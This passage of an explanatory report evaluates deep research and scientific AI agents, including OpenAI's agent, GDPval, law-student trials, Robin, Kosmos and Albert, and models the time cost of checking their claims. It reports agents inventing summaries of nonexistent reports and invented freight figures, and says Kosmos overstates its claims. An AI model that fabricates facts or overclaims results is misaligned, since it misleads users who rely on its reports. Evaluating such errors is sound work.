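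One possible explanation is that a search for an imaginary report returns real pages about Goldman Sachs, encryption and irrigation, and the agent builds a plausible summary from them. A model without search has no such material and may be quicker to doubt that the report exists. The comparison is rough, because a company's products may run on different models and the percentages suggest there were only 23 such questions. Search need not cause the problem, since Grok's agent recognised 82.6% of the imaginary reports as imaginary.

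Search helped when the answer depended on what real documents contain. In one task, systems had to compare how two companies' annual reports discussed a particular risk, when at most one of the reports discussed it. The plain models almost always failed, while the agents could check the reports and sometimes noticed that the discussion was missing. But when systems had to collect the same figure from several similar reports and some did not give it, the right answer was a table with an empty cell, and all 16 systems failed every time.

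These results fit with those from PersonQA. Search makes a model less likely to invent a fact that is online and fairly easy to find, because the model can read it instead of relying on memory. When the fact is missing, an agent may still invent it, as Google's agent did with the freight figures. Search also makes new errors possible, such as using a figure from the wrong year or citing a page that doesn't support the claim. Readers can at least check for these errors in the cited source, whereas an uncited answer from memory gives them no source to check.

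Adding a step to check the evidence before writing helps a little. Liu and colleagues built an agent on GPT-5 that saved a record of every search. They then added tools that compared sources and downgraded claims without evidence. The tools raised the agent's score on their test from 10.5% to 13.3%, compared with 11.4% for OpenAI's agent. On DeepResearch Bench, the tools added about 2 points.

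## Results in professional and scientific work

A report with errors can still be worth having if it saves more time than its reader spends finding and fixing them. Tests with answer keys can't measure this because they don't record how long a person would have taken or how good their work would have been. There is less evidence from real work than from exams, and most of it concerns whole products, so it seldom separates the tools' contribution from the model's.

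### OpenAI's test on expert tasks

When it launched deep research, OpenAI reported an internal test on expert-level tasks from a range of fields, in which specialists judged that the agent had automated several hours of difficult manual investigation. The agent's pass rate tracked a task's estimated economic value more closely than the hours a person would need to complete it. OpenAI's explanation was that models and people find different things difficult. An agent may complete an eight-hour task that consists mostly of tedious lookups but fail a one-hour task because it gets a key judgement wrong.

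One early reader of the charts estimated the agent's pass rates at about 15% to 25%. Its usefulness also depends on which tasks it failed. If it passed three of ten tasks worth $100 each and one of ten tasks worth $1,000 each, it would pass 20% of the tasks but deliver only about 12% of the total value.

OpenAI did not disclose how many tasks it used, what counted as a pass, or how it estimated the hours and values. It also gave no pass rate for the same model without tools. Because the hours were estimates, the test did not measure time saved.

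Within days of Deep Research's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it could do "a single-digit percentage" of all economically valuable tasks, an estimate he called a "very approximate vibe", according to Every's *Does OpenAI’s Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025). Every calculated that if the figure were 5% and each task stood for a job, the product would replace 8.2 million American workers. The same calculation gives 1.6 million workers at 1% and 14.8 million at 9%. But most jobs consist of many tasks, so an agent that could do one task in twenty might change many jobs and eliminate few. By September 2025, Altman expected that AI in general could take over up to 40% of current tasks by the end of the decade, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks* (2025).

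OpenAI documented a later test of professional work, *GDPval* (2025), much better. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and other experts compare the model's work with a professional's. Futurism reports that on 220 tasks GPT-5 did at least as well as the professional just over 40% of the time, compared with 13.7% for GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) rounds this up, saying that "GPT-5-level systems" match or beat professionals on about half the tasks. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that stronger models matter a great deal in professional work. It is weak evidence about web search, because many of the tasks come with the necessary files, up to 17 per task in the set of 220.

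### Early reviews by users

*We're in Deep Research* collects reactions to OpenAI's agent from its first days in February 2025. The economist Kevin Bryan asked it for a draft paper on the American tariff of 1890 that drew on modern trade theory, and thought the result was better than some papers that journals had sent him to review. When he also asked for a theory paper, the agent read a few dozen papers and produced a slight extension of a known model, which he considered far from a new result.

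Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist with early access to the agent, consulted it on two cancer cases, one of them slightly outside Unutmaz's field. Unutmaz called both reports impeccable and compared them to the work of a specialist doctor.

Steve Sokolowski, who was suing a company, was less satisfied. He told the agent to argue for the company and ask the court to dismiss the case. Many of its arguments were weak because it relied on Reddit and on articles lawyers write to attract clients, which oversimplified the law. It also lost track of parts of the complaint. When it worked from the text of actual cases, its arguments seemed good enough to put to a judge, and one was exceptional.

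Another user tried the agent on a specialised subject they knew well. They judged about 90% of the result a coherent summary and 10% total nonsense that a non-expert could not have recognised. People who praised the agent after testing it outside their own fields may have missed similar errors, so their praise is hard to interpret.

All of these reviewers tried only a few prompts, and OpenAI has since changed the product. The agent runs on a newer model, and Sokolowski could now keep it away from Reddit by limiting its searches to trusted sites. Omissions are harder to fix this way, and in more recent audits agents still missed most of the papers that specialists had cited.

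### Trials with law students

A randomised trial assigns a tool by chance, so it can estimate how the same work would have gone without the tool, which a reviewer can't know. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and had others work without it. They timed each task and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster on every kind of task but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

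Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: o1-preview, an early version of o1, and Vincent, a vLex product that retrieves legal sources and answers from them. Michigan Law (2025) reports that 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, with two done without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The researchers randomised which tool went with which task. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025).

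Neither tool is a deep research agent, but the trial shows that long reasoning and retrieval can each improve professional work without the other. It can't show whether combining them would improve it further, because no student had both for the same task.

Schwarcz also took part in a newer trial in which about 100 law students synthesised legal materials, applied the rules they found in them and revised their analysis. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60%. Students who used AI at the start did better later even after losing access to it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Schwarcz attributes this to a better grasp of the governing law.

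If a trial of this kind times students until they hand in their work, the measured time includes checking the AI's output. But students may check less carefully than a lawyer whose client will rely on the result. They also have less experience, so an established lawyer might gain less from the same tools.

### Drug candidates tested in the laboratory

Some scientific agents combine literature search with code, much as deep research products do, but also analyse experimental data. FutureHouse, the laboratory that disputed many of HLE's official answers, released one called Robin in May 2025. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts when a scientist gives the system the name of a disease. The system searches the literature and proposes ten possible mechanisms, with a laboratory test for each. A language model compares the proposals in pairs to rank them.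 Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in the best test and ranks them the same way. People choose from the list, run the experiments and return the data, which another agent analyses by writing code. Robin uses the results to propose the next round of drugs.

The team tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells behind the retina clear away debris. The first five candidates included Y-27632, a compound that one earlier paper had shown to help sluggish cells of this type. Ten more drugs followed in the second round, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

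Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake by 650%, while a human analysis found an increase of only 75%. Both results support the idea that the drug has an effect.

The 2025 paper described ripasudil as a "novel treatment". When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, the abstract referred more cautiously to "promising therapeutic candidates", as Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) shows. According to Ghareeb's *Robin* (2026), the new version added tests in cells taken directly from human tissue and a second candidate, KL001, which has not yet been given to people. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed the analysis agent's conclusions. None of this shows that either drug helps patients, and Nature Asia notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

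*Nature* published a paper on Google's Co-Scientist on the same day. The system's agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) says that most of the computation goes into checking the hypotheses, using web search and databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. Some of the leukaemia drugs the system suggested inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory. In both projects, people ran the experiments, and the agents mainly contributed by connecting findings already in the literature.

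### How Kosmos works and how often it is right

Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, announced Robin's successor, Kosmos, in November 2025, along with Edison Scientific, the commercial spin-out of FutureHouse that runs it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how it works. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad aim, such as finding why certain brain cells are vulnerable to ageing. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks at a time, divided between an agent that searches the literature and one that writes code to analyse the data. It adds a summary of each result to a structured record, which the team calls a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks.

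A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. In each run, Kosmos reads an average of 1,500 papers and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code. It then reports its main findings, linking every statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had used. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature. The published percentages imply these counts:

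| Type of statement | Supported | Checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was much less reliable when it had to interpret its results. The accuracy estimate for these interpretations is based on only 19 synthesis statements, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. But Mitchener and colleagues also noticed that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether an analysis was worth doing.

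In one of the Kosmos team's own examples, the system's calculation was sound, but its explanation may well be wrong. Kosmos and a human team both analysed genetic data on scarring of the heart muscle, and both identified the protein SOD2 as the leading candidate for a protective effect. They agreed on 31 of the 32 proteins that each had found significant. Kosmos then proposed that a particular genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting the place where a small regulatory molecule binds, but current databases list no predicted binding site there. Laboratory tests were still under way when the paper came out.

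In another case, Kosmos analysed data on chilled mouse brains and reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers. Nine of its 15 top molecules matched theirs. The researchers had not yet released their paper, so leaked answers can't explain this result.

The team also estimated how much human work a run replaces. It allowed 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. For an average run, that gives

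(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

where 166 is the number of data analyses and 174 is the number of working hours in a month. Seven research groups that worked with Kosmos gave a higher average, of 6.1 months. Neither figure comes from timing people at the same work. The calculation also assumes that a person would read all 1,500 papers, when an expert might know which 50 matter. And by the groups' estimates, a run of 20 cycles did only about twice as much work as a run of five.

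### An outside check

In *When AI Does Science* (2025), Nusrat and Nusrat, who don't work for Edison, audited three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation. They compared each claimed pattern with the patterns that randomly chosen genes produce in the same data.

One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, and 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, so the authors rejected the hypothesis. Another was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. The set ranked patients better than 98% of random sets did, but the difference in risk was not unusually large, and the authors called the result uncertain.

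The remaining hypothesis was that two genes predict how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than chance, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched, and the authors counted it as a discovery. That may be generous, because if the data covered 20,000 genes, about 78 would do as well as CDO1, and Kosmos could search among them. The audit used the same data as Kosmos, so the finding still needs confirmation in new cells.

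Some later work uses better checks. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, published in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues had experts assess five case studies of OpenScientist, an open-source agent. In one, the agent built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it had not seen. A model based on a chance pattern in the original data would probably have failed that test.

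In 2025, scientists could not intervene during a Kosmos run. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that discusses its approach with the user and accepts feedback as it works. This version also drops the specialist tools of earlier ones, because newer models can write the code they need. The 79.4% accuracy figure comes from the older system.

### Code and memory in simulated experiments

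None of these projects compared the same scientific agent with and without one of its tools. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) made that comparison in simulation for *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, and built an agent called Albert that plans experiments and runs them on imaginary instruments.

One problem was to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, with a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. In the basic version, the model could only operate the instruments. Other versions let it write and run Python, keep advice on strategy from earlier attempts, or do both. Each model made 50 attempts with each version. Rowstron and Chadha found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from adding Python and saved advice.

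The models used code very differently. GPT-5.4 mostly wrote short scripts to test small changes to its best mixture, and averaged about 35 experiments. Gemini 3.1 often built large optimisation programs and averaged about 159. It found better materials, but the extra experiments greatly increased its costs. Code execution was useful only to a model that could select calculations worth running.

In a separate test, Albert had to discover the laws of five invented worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha changed only the model and kept the scaffold and instruments the same, so tools can't explain why scores rose significantly with models released over the previous six months. Nor could the models have looked the rules up or remembered them. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring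 was lenient, since it took the best of three runs and did not penalise false rules, which a working scientist would have to identify.

### The cost of checking

Estimates of the time an agent saves often leave out the time its user spends on checking. Suppose a report takes a person H hours to write by hand. With an agent, the person spends p hours on instructions and then checks n claims, at c hours each. If a share e of the claims is wrong and each error takes r hours to correct, the net saving is

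H − p − nc − ner

In a hypothetical case, a person would need ten hours to write a report without an agent. Writing instructions for the agent takes 15 minutes, and its report contains 60 claims. Checking them at four minutes each takes four hours. Correcting the 20% that are wrong, at 15 minutes each, takes another three. The person spends 7.25 hours in total and saves 2.75, much less than the nearly ten hours the agent seemed to save.

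If the error rate fell to 5%, corrections would take 45 minutes and the saving would rise to five hours. The saving could never exceed 5.75 hours without faster checking, because the person would still have to check every claim. At an error rate of about 38%, the agent would save no time.

A user may choose to check only the most important claims. Checking 15 of the 60 would take an hour and correcting the three errors among them another 45 minutes, for a saving of eight hours. About nine errors would remain in the other 45 claims. That may be acceptable when choosing a coat, as one early user of OpenAI's agent did, but probably not in a court filing. The formula also doesn't account for omissions or for errors the user misses while checking.

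Kosmos links each claim to its precise source, which makes checking faster, but a run still produces three or four reports of about 25 claims each. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 21 of the run's claims would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries and that no automatic method can do it reliably. Their estimates that a run does four to six months of work do not subtract that time.

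The time and money needed to check a result also differ greatly between fields. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that a computer can verify a proposed solution in mathematics or program search almost immediately and at negligible cost, so an agent can generate huge numbers of candidates and discard the failures. A biological experiment is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question. Zitnik cites several findings by AI agents that laboratories have confirmed, but says evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". By Amdahl's law, proposing hypotheses faster will speed up biology very little if laboratories can't test more of them.
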